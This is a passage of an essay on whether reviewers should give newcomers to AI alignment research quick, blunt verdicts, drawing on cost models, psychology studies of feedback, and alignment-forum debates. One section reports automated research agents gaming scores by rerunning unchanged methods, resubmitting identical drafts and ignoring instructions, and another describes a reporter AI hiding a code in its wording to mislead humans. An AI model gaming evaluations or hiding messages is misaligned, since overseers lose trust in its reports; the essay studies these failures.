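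The calculation assumes that the verdict arrives at the start. If it arrives three months into the six, and the author learns at a steady rate, the saving falls by half, to about 1.6 months. This is why the argument is for fast feedback, and why Kwa regretted hearing Shlegeris's objections so late.

The saving also shrinks as the author learns more from the failed work:

| Months worth keeping as learning (*L*) | Expected saving in months |
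|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 |

Kwa's description of the abandoned directions suggests that *L* is low, while Gillen's account of his repeated repairs suggests that it is high. The right value probably depends on what the author does. An author who spends six months building software to collect ratings may learn about software but almost nothing about alignment, whereas one who spends that time attacking and repairing the proposal on paper may learn what a specialist would want them to learn.

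johnswentworth's five years are therefore not a suitable value for *T*. They cover everything a newcomer does on the way to useful work, including learning the subject, and no verdict on a first idea could remove most of that.

The result is much less sensitive to *p*. ARC gave about one prize for every six proposals. If prize-winning proposals count as good, *p* rises from 0.02 to about 0.16, and the saving falls only from 3.1 months to 2.7. A higher *p* matters more for the harm from rejecting good ideas, which the formula leaves out.

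The formula also assumes that an author stops work after a correct rejection. A bare verdict saves less time than a reasoned one partly because authors are less likely to stop after it. An author who reads only "This does not solve alignment" can't tell whether the reviewer found a flaw or just skimmed the first page, and may reasonably carry on. Suppose half of authors stop after a bare verdict and nine in ten after a reasoned one. With the original values, the bare verdict saves about 1.6 months and the reasoned verdict about 2.8.

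The reason for a verdict can also replace some of the learning the author gives up by stopping. If the author learns from it in a minute what would otherwise have taken one of the two useful months, the saving from a reasoned verdict rises to about 3.5 months. The author can then apply the same reason to the next idea, and may avoid spending another six months on a proposal with the same flaw.

Another family of contest entries shows how much an author can do with the reason a proposal fails. These entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if a second AI found its answers useful, since honest answers ought to be informative. The simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words, so that the second AI learns a lot while the human reader is misled. Some entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another.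 To defeat those versions, the Alignment Research Center had to assume that a reporter could hide its code in claims that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It gave prizes to the versions that required this extra assumption, and only honourable mentions to those that the simple code defeated.

ARC also offered short replies to people who sent in a rough outline, if it had time. Its five example replies ranged from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify", and only one named an issue for the author to address. But ARC had already published its counterexamples, so an author whose clearly explained outline didn't qualify could look through them for the one that defeated it.

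## When a quick verdict is wrong

The savings formula counts only ideas that really are bad, but reviewers sometimes reject an idea that deserved further work. An author who accepts such a false rejection saves a few months but loses whatever the idea would have been worth.

### The argument under johnswentworth's post

Commenters on johnswentworth's post about newcomers' bad ideas disagreed about how serious this danger is. moridinamael worried that reviewers reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject ideas because they are guaranteed to fail. If no idea is guaranteed to work, which may be true, the field would be left with underdeveloped ideas, each abandoned early because someone found a way it might fail.

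johnswentworth accepted that this could happen but thought people mostly misunderstand the objections. "Your plan fails in case X" sounds like a complaint that the plan isn't guaranteed to work. He says the important part is usually that the plan fails in a broad class of cases, and X is only an example. Advanced AI will bring surprises that nobody has thought of, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice.

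This is a good answer to someone who offers a complete solution and responds to the fake diamond by adding a second camera. But the reviewer may misjudge how far a failure generalises. Even if the reviewer is right, more work might make the plan robust.

Quintin Pope doubted that people can make such judgements reliably. He thought it was very difficult to reason correctly without experiments, and that alignment researchers dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly, often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI for making its user smile. He called this a terrible idea that would probably fail, but said nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it must.

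johnswentworth replied that in such a young field nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea fails, or that it works, and that people can decide without proof. If an idea looks unlikely to work, the choice with the highest expected value is to dismiss it and move on. One or two people might pursue it anyway, so that the field's bets are less alike.

He first said that fragile plans are guaranteed to fail, but now makes the weaker claim that dismissed ideas look unlikely to work. He also leaves out how much an idea would be worth if it did work, which affects its expected value. Graham (2021) points out in *Crazy New Ideas* that a 10% chance of success is worth taking if success would make things more than ten times better. Pope's objection therefore still holds against confident verdicts, though Pope himself was willing to give a tentative one.

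*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for Pope. In the experiment, 25 researchers in natural language processing looked at pairs of ideas from published papers and predicted which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five of them judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the 45 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were known, averaged only 60%.

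The task was harder in one way than judging a newcomer's proposal, because both ideas in each pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. The experts also had no chance to use a counterexample. A reviewer who can describe exactly how a convincing wrong answer gets full marks has a much better basis for a verdict than one who thinks an idea sounds unpromising. The result is a reason to distrust verdicts based only on how promising an idea sounds, even when they come from specialists.

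evhub's comment, that training AI to help align AI is a set of reasonable research topics and not yet a solution, survives completely. It is compatible with everything johnswentworth says about robustness, because a topic doesn't have to be robust to be worth studying. Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, from an alignment start-up, makes a similar case from the history of science. Copernicus's model of the solar system at first predicted observations less well than the one it replaced, and later astronomers corrected it. A commenter there replies that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage. The essay's modern examples are also of researchers who already understand the standard problems, so it gives less support to newcomers who don't.

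Radford Neal raised a different problem. When a mentor tells a newcomer that an idea won't work because of Y, the argument about Y may itself be wrong, and the field may need someone to notice. A newcomer used to accepting the mentor's dismissals is less likely to do so. johnswentworth avoids the problem by giving his mentees few verdicts, but Neal's objection still applies to reviewers who give them freely.

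### The cost of a false rejection

The savings formula needs a second term to cover this error:

expected net saving = (1 − *p*) × *s* × (*T* − *L*) − *p* × *f* × (*V* − *T*)

Here *f* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a good idea, and *V* is the value of a good idea in months of work. An author who drops a good idea loses *V* but doesn't spend *T* months working on it, so the net loss is *V* − *T*.

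In the earlier example, 2% of ideas were good, reviewers rejected 80% of the bad ones, and working on a bad idea took six months, two of which were useful. Suppose reviewers also reject 30% of the good ideas. Correct rejections still save about 3.1 months per idea reviewed, while wrong rejections lose 0.02 × 0.3 × (*V* − 6) months, where *V* is the value of a good idea in months. The two are equal when *V* is about 529. If a good idea is worth less than that, an author does better on average by accepting the verdict.

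The threshold falls quickly if good ideas are more common or reviewers are less accurate:

| Share of ideas that are good (*p*) | Chance of rejecting a good one (*f*) | Break-even value of a good idea, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 529 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 64 |

A threshold of 529 months is 44 years of one person's work, but an idea that saved a hundred researchers six months each would exceed it, at 600 months. With a threshold of 64 months, accepting the verdict would be a mistake on average if the idea saved just eleven researchers six months each.

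A high threshold doesn't show that the reviewer has any skill. If 2% of ideas were good and a reviewer rejected 80% of ideas at random, authors would still gain by obeying unless a good idea was worth more than 202 months. Under these assumptions, almost any advice to abandon first ideas would save time, because so few are good. The specialist's knowledge raises the threshold from 202 months to 529.

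The right value of *p* also depends on who proposes the idea. Graham thinks most implausible ideas can reasonably be dismissed, but not those from sensible people with deep expertise, possibly in another field. Such people know how odd the idea sounds and propose it anyway, which suggests they know something the listener doesn't. He recommends asking them questions before giving an opinion. An experienced cryptographer with a first alignment idea may therefore belong in the lower half of the table, despite being as new to alignment as a student.

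### Mistakes that reviewers share

Wrongly rejecting an idea once does limited damage if someone else soon proposes it and gets a better answer. This is quite likely if newcomers keep starting from the same short list of ideas.

Suppose five newcomers independently have the same good idea, and each shows it to a different reviewer who has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the reviewers make independent mistakes, all five will reject it only about once in 400 times. If they all rely on the same mistaken argument, all five will reject it 30% of the time. Each reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but the field is over a hundred times more likely to lose the idea when they share the mistake. Getting a second opinion doesn't help a newcomer either, because the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake.

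johnswentworth's post begins with a version of this problem. He argues against funding almost everyone who wants to try alignment research because newcomers' ideas are too alike to be independent bets. The same reasoning applies to critics who learned their objections from the same few people and documents. foodforthought, a commenter who describes themselves as a senior researcher from another discipline, adds that insiders in a young field also share concepts, tools and analogies, so a lot of effort goes into a small part of what they could explore.

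A shared verdict can also affect who gets funding. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, says funders will usually support a promising newcomer for a few months of learning, but that a newcomer who only wants to work on one of the ideas johnswentworth lists won't get funding without "a really great argument". If the shared objection to that idea is wrong, the people most interested in finding the mistake will have trouble paying for the work.

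It is hard to know how often alignment reviewers make the same errors. The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited for their forecasting test shared few errors. On average, an expert agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. But the experts were predicting benchmark results, for which they had no standard list of objections. Alignment reviewers often have such a list and rely on it most in their quickest verdicts, so they may share more errors.

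### Sheltering an idea before testing it

Some LessWrong users call a fragile new idea a "butterfly idea", because testing it too early can crush it. Its author can't explain it well yet, so a critic may refute a poor version of a good idea. The author uses the label to ask others to help develop the idea before anyone attacks it. Listeners can help more freely because nobody will take their encouragement as agreement.

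Sheltering early ideas would reduce false rejections of those that are merely badly explained. It wouldn't help the ratings proposal, which has a fundamental flaw, and its author might spend the sheltered period building software. Developing someone's idea takes far more attention than judging it. A specialist with 12 minutes can't do it for a stranger, so shelter will mostly have to come from friends and peers.

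But an author can set a time limit on shelter: "Help me make sense of this for two weeks, then try to break it." In the running example, delaying the verdict by two weeks reduces the expected saving from 3.1 months to 2.9, a loss of about eight days. If the extra work lowered the chance of a false rejection from 30% to 20%, the delay would be worthwhile as long as a good idea was worth more than about 140 months. Open-ended shelter loses much more time, because no saving is left after six months.

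### AI help with alignment research

By 2026 researchers could test one verdict from 2022. johnswentworth had called training an AI to help with alignment the most common bad idea among newcomers from machine learning. Experienced people disagreed about the idea even then. OpenAI's published plan was to use relatively unaligned AI to align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rejected that approach, according to their co-worker Rob, who wrote up their views.

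johnswentworth explained his objection in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares the people using the AI to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. A client this ignorant can't ask for the right thing or recognise a real expert. Worse, the client doesn't notice when the work has failed, so there is nothing to correct on the next attempt. A reviewer of the essay replies that it is easier to check an idea than to invent one, so a cautious client could still benefit.

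*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do one kind of alignment research. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog published the same work under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten known failings in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

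Five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, saw the score and tried again. Between three and five public benchmarks measured each failing. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

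The researchers combined these shares using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. For each failing, they also kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

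The agents' methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failings, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failings. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

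Another trial came closer to what the newcomers of 2022 had in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

If "bad idea" meant that nobody should work on AI help, the verdict now looks like a false rejection. It probably did little harm to individual newcomers, because the models of 2022 were far too weak to run experiments like these. The field didn't lose the idea either, since OpenAI and others pursued it despite the objections. If all the senior researchers had agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, the mistake could have done much more harm.

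The experiment doesn't refute the verdict if the verdict meant that AI help doesn't solve alignment. johnswentworth's objection was about clients who can't tell whether the work has failed. Chen and colleagues chose failings that public benchmarks can measure, so the client could tell. They say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two models in the Sonnet trial were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks, so the trial is weak evidence about aligning a model far more capable than its helper.

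*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why that case is harder even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty on safer models, and then judge how much the results mean. People are often bad at such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is the same flaw as in the ratings proposal. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred reassuring reports could be much weaker evidence than they seem. In most fields later work exposes such errors, but here developers might release a misaligned AI before that happens.

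### Testing instead of judging

If a newcomer's idea is a training method for a failing that already has good benchmarks, it may be cheaper to test it with automated agents than to ask an expert about it. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, or about $6 for each of 150 attempts, not counting the graphics processor. At $150 an hour, a specialist's 12-minute verdict costs $30.

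Testing a proposal may also be more informative than a quick verdict. On three of the seven failings, no proposal from the experienced researchers both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities. The researchers presumably expected their proposals to work, and if the forecasting test is any guide, a specialist reading them might also have had trouble predicting the failures.

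But a test is only as good as its measure of success. Someone who tested the ratings proposal by counting approvals would conclude that it worked. Anthropic's report on an earlier experiment with automated researchers concludes that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main difficulty. Designing them is hard for newcomers, who often don't know which failure to measure.

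The agents may also pursue the score in ways the author didn't intend. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Arcadia Impact, which runs similar experiments, had more trouble with a more open-ended task. It asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post and used language models to judge the drafts. The judges were inconsistent, once giving identical text scores of 5.75 and 3.0, so the agents kept resubmitting the same draft. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, and the agents had ignored requests to try something else.

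Even the more successful runs took work to interpret, because each produced a couple of hundred submissions in increasingly obscure jargon. In one run, a researcher who knew the task well missed an agent gaming the score and reported that everything had gone smoothly. A newcomer with a promising graph and two hundred pages of output might need more of a specialist's time than one with a page of notes.

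Some ideas are supposed to work on AI that can outwit its supervisors. A successful test on present models doesn't show whether they would, and a counterexample may still settle that question faster. For more modest ideas, a reviewer can spend the same two minutes naming the result that would show the idea had failed. For the ratings proposal, the reviewer could suggest checking whether the answers become more correct, not just more popular. The author could then run the experiment and find out whether the reviewer was right.

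## Whether softening hides the message

Naming the result that would refute an idea helps only if the author realises that the reviewer expects the idea to fail. The third premise in the case for bluntness is that softening makes this harder to recognise. Softening takes reviewers little time, so the premise depends mostly on its effect on the message. Defenders must show that softened criticism leaves people with too favourable a view, and that the remedy is to leave the softening out. Research on job appraisals supports the first claim fairly well. The second is much weaker, because a reviewer can state a verdict plainly and still be courteous.

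### What managers say and what employees hear

Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*, ran six studies with 1,883 people, using real appraisals in one organisation and role plays with MBA students, undergraduates and online participants. Managers overestimated how accurately employees perceived the feedback they were given, especially when it was negative. Psychologists call this the illusion of transparency, in which people are so aware of their own thoughts that they assume others can see them too.

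Schaerer and Swaab (2019) describe their team's workplace study in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, a summary for managers. The team surveyed 173 managers and 566 employees at a multinational nonprofit. The employees rated how well they thought they had done in a recent appraisal, and the managers predicted those ratings. The ratings were higher than the managers predicted, and the gap widened as the feedback became more negative.

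The researchers also pooled their results, including 11 of their own unpublished studies, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If the employees' views and the managers' predictions both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then about 62% of the time a randomly chosen employee would have a rosier view than a randomly chosen manager predicted. Without any illusion, the figure would be 50%. Softened criticism therefore often misleads people, but many still understand it.

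In an invented example from INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self sabotage when giving negative feedback*, a manager who is fed up with an employee's missed deadlines tells him she is pleased with his progress but would like him to work on his time management. She believes she has told him his lateness is harming the department and has to stop, but he concludes he is doing well enough apart from a few minor issues.

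The employee hasn't misread anything, since the manager never said what she meant. This fits the experiments, in which Schaerer and colleagues traced the illusion to managers' indirect wording and not to bias among employees. An earlier version of the research, *Transparency illusions in performance appraisals*, also ruled out misinterpretation by employees. This helps the case for bluntness, because an author can't recover a verdict by reading more carefully if the reply doesn't contain it.

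But the experiments also tested remedies, none of which instructed managers to be less polite. In one experiment, 117 MBA students played managers and reviewed people recruited online. The gap disappeared among students whom the researchers had warned beforehand that the employees were unlikely to see the evaluation as they did. It also disappeared in another study when the employee asked for feedback "as accurately as possible". In a third, managers communicated more accurately when they could earn $10 if the employee correctly estimated the rating.

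Indirect wording had caused the problem, so the managers probably became more direct. But INSEAD Knowledge concludes that managers can criticise clearly and directly while remaining respectful and considerate.

The cause of the illusion should also worry defenders of fast feedback. Schaerer and colleagues think managers are unclear because they aren't motivated enough to work out how their words will come across, often because they're too busy. A specialist answering a stranger's idea between meetings is in the same position, and may send two blunt sentences and still assume that the author can see the rest of the argument.

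Managers also have more reason to soften an appraisal than a reviewer has when replying to a stranger, because they have to keep working with the people they criticise. They judge a year of mixed performance, while a reviewer may be judging one proposal with one fatal flaw, which is easier to state. But an employee knows what a manager's faint praise usually means, while a newcomer doesn't know the reviewer well enough to tell. The direction of the effect probably carries over to reviewers better than its size does.

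The order of a reply may matter as much as its warmth. HCAMag's *Why what you said isn't always what your employees hear* recounts a case from the linguist Deborah Tannen. A manager who wanted real revisions to a report began her feedback with everything that was working. The employee's next draft contained none of the changes she had asked for, and he told her, "You said it was okay the way it was." He had taken the praise as her main point and the changes as an afterthought. This is only an anecdote, but the obvious fix is to put the changes first and the praise after them.

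Even a clear verdict may not convince its recipient. In *The future of feedback*, Gnepp, Klayman and colleagues (2020) found that people who received negative or mixed feedback doubted its accuracy. An author can understand "This does not solve alignment" and still decide that the reviewer is wrong, in which case blunter wording wouldn't help.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

Defenders of bluntness might reply that people who worry about being kind tend to say nothing, even if courteous clarity is possible in principle. Psychologists call this reluctance to share bad news the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", a name Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave it in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed an experiment to separate the effect of unpleasant news from other influences, such as the messenger's relationship with the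 recipient or an expected reward or punishment.

Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 165 people tell a friend or a stranger that they had scored high or low on a fake test. People took longer to begin when the score was low, and the delay didn't differ significantly between friends and strangers. In another experiment, 114 people each told a stranger that they had received a high, medium or low score. The lower the score, the longer people waited and the more reluctant they felt.

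In videos from the first experiment, some of the messengers questioned whether the test was valid, but only when they had a low score to report. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw and then adds "but I'm really no expert on this" may be doing the same. This softening is worse than adding a compliment, because it weakens the verdict itself.

The messengers may be protecting themselves as well as the recipient. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), a study of 165 pairs of women, the results fit concern about one's own image better than concern for the recipient. In a later experiment, reported in Dibble's *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (2017), students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score. On a seven-point scale, their average reluctance to share it was 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Reluctance,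 however, was closely related to fear of distressing the friend and only weakly to fear of being blamed.

Reviewers critiquing a stranger's work have no friendship to protect, so concern about their own image may be more relevant. If so, softening sometimes serves the critic too.

Most alignment feedback is written, which may help. The 2017 paper cites work by Sussman and Sproull, who found that people gave bad news more fully and with less distortion by email than face to face. But Dibble's students felt about equally reluctant whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Writing may therefore make people's replies more accurate without making them more willing to reply.

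People are also reluctant to pass bad news to strangers they will never meet. Researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports that finders in every city except Madrid sent on more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important. This is closer to emailing a stranger than to talking with a friend, but the finders were only passing news on, while a reviewer has to judge the idea and take responsibility for the judgement.

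People who speak honestly often find that it goes better than they expected. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days, or to imagine doing so. Being honest was more pleasant and did less harm to relationships than people predicted. They did not misjudge being kind in this way. In a separate laboratory experiment, people who gave honest negative feedback overestimated how badly the other person would react.

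Dungan and Epley (2024), in *Surprisingly Good Talk*, found the same kind of error in recalled, imagined, simulated and real confrontations. They attribute it partly to people focusing on what might go wrong. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, add that people who overestimate the hurt may become less willing to be honest.

People also want feedback more than potential critics realise, as *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) found across five experiments with 1,984 people. In a pilot study, only 2.6% of people mentioned the food or lipstick on a survey administrator's face. In a public-speaking contest, speakers who got less constructive feedback improved less.

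These are good reasons for a reviewer to give the verdict instead of staying silent, but the studies' settings limit how far they apply to alignment. According to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, participants in Levine and Cohen's feedback experiment criticised someone close to them, who had other evidence of their goodwill. Abi-Esber and colleagues studied only problems that the recipient could fix, such as a smudge that takes a moment to wipe off, whereas a newcomer to alignment may have to give up the whole idea.

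Honesty is also different from bluntness. Levine and Cohen define honesty as speaking in line with one's beliefs, thoughts and feelings, so a reviewer who admires the effort behind a failed proposal can honestly say so. The experiments compare what people expected from honesty with what happened. The case for bluntness needs a comparison they don't make, between the same verdict with and without an opening courtesy.

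### Hedges that report real doubt

*I beg you to follow Crocker's Rules* makes that comparison with examples that change more than the tone. In one, a programmer apologises for a long message and says there might be an issue with the caching layer, which stores data for quick reuse. The blunt rewrite says that the caching layer adds 400 milliseconds to some requests and attaches the evidence. The rewrite is much better, mainly because it contains a measurement, and adding "Hope you had a good weekend!" before that measurement would do no harm.

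The rewrite also presents a suspicion as a fact. If the programmer wasn't sure, the original "might" was part of the information. Similarly, a reviewer can drop a hedge added only to soften the criticism, but dropping one that expresses real doubt makes the reply less accurate.

Authors may struggle to tell which kind of hedge they are reading. In *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011) review evidence that politeness takes mental effort to interpret and leaves people unsure what a speaker means. They think this uncertainty can be useful when little is at stake but dangerous when a pilot faces an emergency or a patient is choosing a treatment. They also think misunderstandings are especially likely when the stakes are high.

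Suppose a reviewer writes that raters may "sometimes" accept a convincing wrong answer. One author takes the word literally and decides the problem is rare. Another suspects the reviewer is being polite and means "nearly always". A polite hedge can therefore make a verdict seem milder or harsher than the reviewer intended. Misreading it is less dangerous than in a cockpit, because the author can reread the message and ask what it means.

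Vague hedges are hard to interpret even without any politeness. Schaerer and Swaab warn managers against the phrase "a real possibility", which people take to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a proposal fails could write that there is a real possibility it fails, state flatly that it fails, or give the number. One way to compare these replies is by the expected squared error of the author's resulting belief:

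0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

Here *q* is the chance of failure that the author takes from the reply, and the reviewer's 70% is assumed to be right. A lower score is better.

| Reply | Chance of failure the author infers | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm about 70% sure this fails" | 70% | 0.21 |
| "There's a real possibility this fails," with a high reading | 80% | 0.22 |
| "This fails" | 100% | 0.30 |
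| "There's a real possibility this fails," with a low reading | 20% | 0.46 |

Defenders of bluntness are right that a vague hedge can be worse than no hedge, but stating the uncertainty as a number is better than either. It is also clear and adds only a few words.

Stating a probability matters much less when the flaw is familiar. If the reviewer is 98% sure, "This fails" has an expected error of 0.02, and giving the exact percentage reduces that by less than 0.001. A reviewer can safely leave the hedge out of a reply to the ratings proposal, if the verdict is only that it doesn't solve alignment. But when the ideas were unfamiliar, the researchers forecasting which of two would work did no better than a coin toss, so they had good reason to hedge.

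### Two projects that were "not totally useless"

Reviewers who dislike social niceties can still leave people unsure what they think. In the discussion recorded by Bird Concept and colleagues, Thomas Kwa describes his mentor Nate Soares as someone who "basically changes nothing about his behavior for social reasons". Kwa was frustrated that the team's work lacked concrete problems, so he asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the team's main direction.

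They thought of two projects. One was to get a system whose workings people can inspect to solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve through common sense. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer the style of one work to another. Kwa worked on both intermittently for a few months, made little progress, and went back for advice. Soares said he wasn't very excited about either. In Kwa's paraphrase, Soares hadn't seen the relevance, but if Kwa felt excited, "I could see this not being totally useless".

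Soares, who had only skimmed the discussion, remembers the exchanges differently. As he tells it, Kwa would ask whether some "fake project" would work, and Soares would answer that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should go for it if he felt he had something to learn. Soares says he was partly trying to teach Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results.

The two accounts agree on what caused the trouble. Soares doubted that the projects would help with alignment but was willing to let Kwa try them. Kwa had asked what Soares would approve of, and took the permission as approval. Soares may not have been softening his message, since he says he meant both the doubt and the encouragement. He was answering both whether the work would help solve alignment and whether Kwa might learn from it.

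He could have said the two things separately: "I don't expect either project to help with alignment. If you're curious, they may still teach you something." That is no harsher than what he said, and it would have let Kwa decide whether the lesson was worth a few months.

The team also had trouble with Soares's more confident statements. Kwa says that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would make extremely non-obvious claims about alignment as if they were saying that grass is green, without really explaining them. Soares once pointed out that an AI trained to have a desirable property might not learn it well. His analogy was that someone could train Kwa to predict the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and Kwa still wouldn't be able to beat grandmasters. Kwa thought this was an unhelpful way to explain the flaw, an example of how a critic can give a blunt verdict without making the reason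 clear.

Peter Barnett, another member of the team, thinks Soares also left the project's purpose unstated. It later seemed to Barnett that Soares had always meant the team to study cognition, but Barnett didn't remember this being the goal at the start. He guesses that Soares was testing whether the team would find good directions on its own, or believed that telling people what to do goes badly. Barnett says that "you can tell people to do things and sometimes they will do them", and thinks the team would have chosen better work early on if it had known the goal.

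These are one team's recollections of a long mentorship, and they may not apply to a stranger's much shorter exchange with a reviewer. But a stranger has even less chance to discover a misunderstanding, since Kwa could at least go back to Soares and ask.

### What the critic doesn't hear

Clear communication also depends on what the author feels able to say in return. According to Kwa, Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach. Kwa thinks this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". He had many disagreements with Soares and thought Soares could probably have changed his mind on some of them. But he was too afraid to raise them all, and expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair if he did. Barnett also found the conversations uncomfortable.

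Bluntness isn't to blame for this, since a critic can calmly say "This fails, and here is why", and one who avoids every negative word can still sigh. Distress is also different from contempt. Kwa said he had little resentment towards Soares, who he thought was acting rationally given his views. But the effect on the team was much the same as if Soares had discouraged disagreement on purpose. Soares lost the chance to correct the team's mistakes and to find out about his own.

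The second loss matters because reviewers sometimes reject good ideas. Suppose they initially reject 30% of them, as in the earlier example. If half of the rejected authors object and persuade the reviewer, the share falls to 15%. If only one in ten dares to object, it falls only to 27%, even if all of them succeed. The author often knows the proposal best and is most likely to notice that the reviewer has misread it.

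A written reply hides the reviewer's mood, so someone submitting a first proposal may imagine irritation behind two curt sentences that the reviewer wrote cheerfully. Abi-Esber and colleagues, citing 2014 work by Yeager and colleagues, note that critical feedback can make a critic seem indifferent, biased or even hostile. Even a reviewer who rules out discussing revisions can add, "But tell me if I've misread the proposal," which keeps the verdict clear and invites the reply the reviewer most needs.

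### A plain verdict with high standards and confidence

Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) and Yeager and colleagues (2014) studied "wise feedback", a way of criticising students' work that deals with this suspicion directly. The critic states the criticism in full, explains that it reflects high standards, and expresses confidence that the student can meet them. The research is mainly about whether students trust the critic and act on the criticism, so it doesn't settle whether people misread softened verdicts. But wise feedback directly challenges the claim that clarity requires bluntness, because the critic doesn't have to change a word of the criticism.

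Here is the terse reply to the ratings proposal in this form:

"This does not solve alignment. Raters reward what looks good to them, so a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a right one. I'm judging it by the standard I'd apply to a colleague's proposal, and I think you can meet that standard."

The last sentence brings the total from 24 words to 43, only one more than the specialist's softened reply to the same proposal, and the verdict is still plain.

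Encouragement can still mislead. An author might read "I think you can reach it" as advice to keep repairing the ratings scheme. A reviewer who thinks the whole approach is hopeless can prevent that reading by adding four words, "with a different approach."

The confidence also has to be real, which is harder with strangers because a reviewer may have seen only one flawed page, while a teacher has usually seen a student's other work. Telling every author that they can reach a colleague's standard would soon become another empty courtesy and would sometimes be false. The reviewer could instead praise something specific, such as "You described the reward precisely enough for me to find the flaw." A reviewer with nothing true and encouraging to say can leave out the last sentence and send the other 24 words.

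## Crocker's rules and consent to bluntness

A reviewer who sends a newcomer only the plain verdict and its reason may still worry about hurting them. The fourth premise in the case for bluntness is that the newcomer can settle this worry in advance by declaring Crocker's rules. But a declaration covers less than it seems to, and people who badly want a senior researcher's attention may not feel free to refuse.

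### What a declaration permits

Crocker's rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, who later became an early contributor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the usual statement of them for sl4.org. *Crock, Crocker, Crockiest*, a LessWrong guide to a meetup exercise, reproduces it in full. People who declare the rules let others put information before niceness and accept full responsibility for their own minds, so if they take offence, the fault is theirs.

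Declaring Crocker's rules does not entitle people to insult others. They also cannot expect others to adopt the rules in return, because Yudkowsky describes declaring them as something people do for themselves, to receive as much information as possible. If a newcomer declares the rules and a specialist replies with two curt sentences, the newcomer still owes the specialist politeness. The meetup guide warns organisers about participants who think their own declaration lets them be rude, and calls them "just wrong in point of fact".

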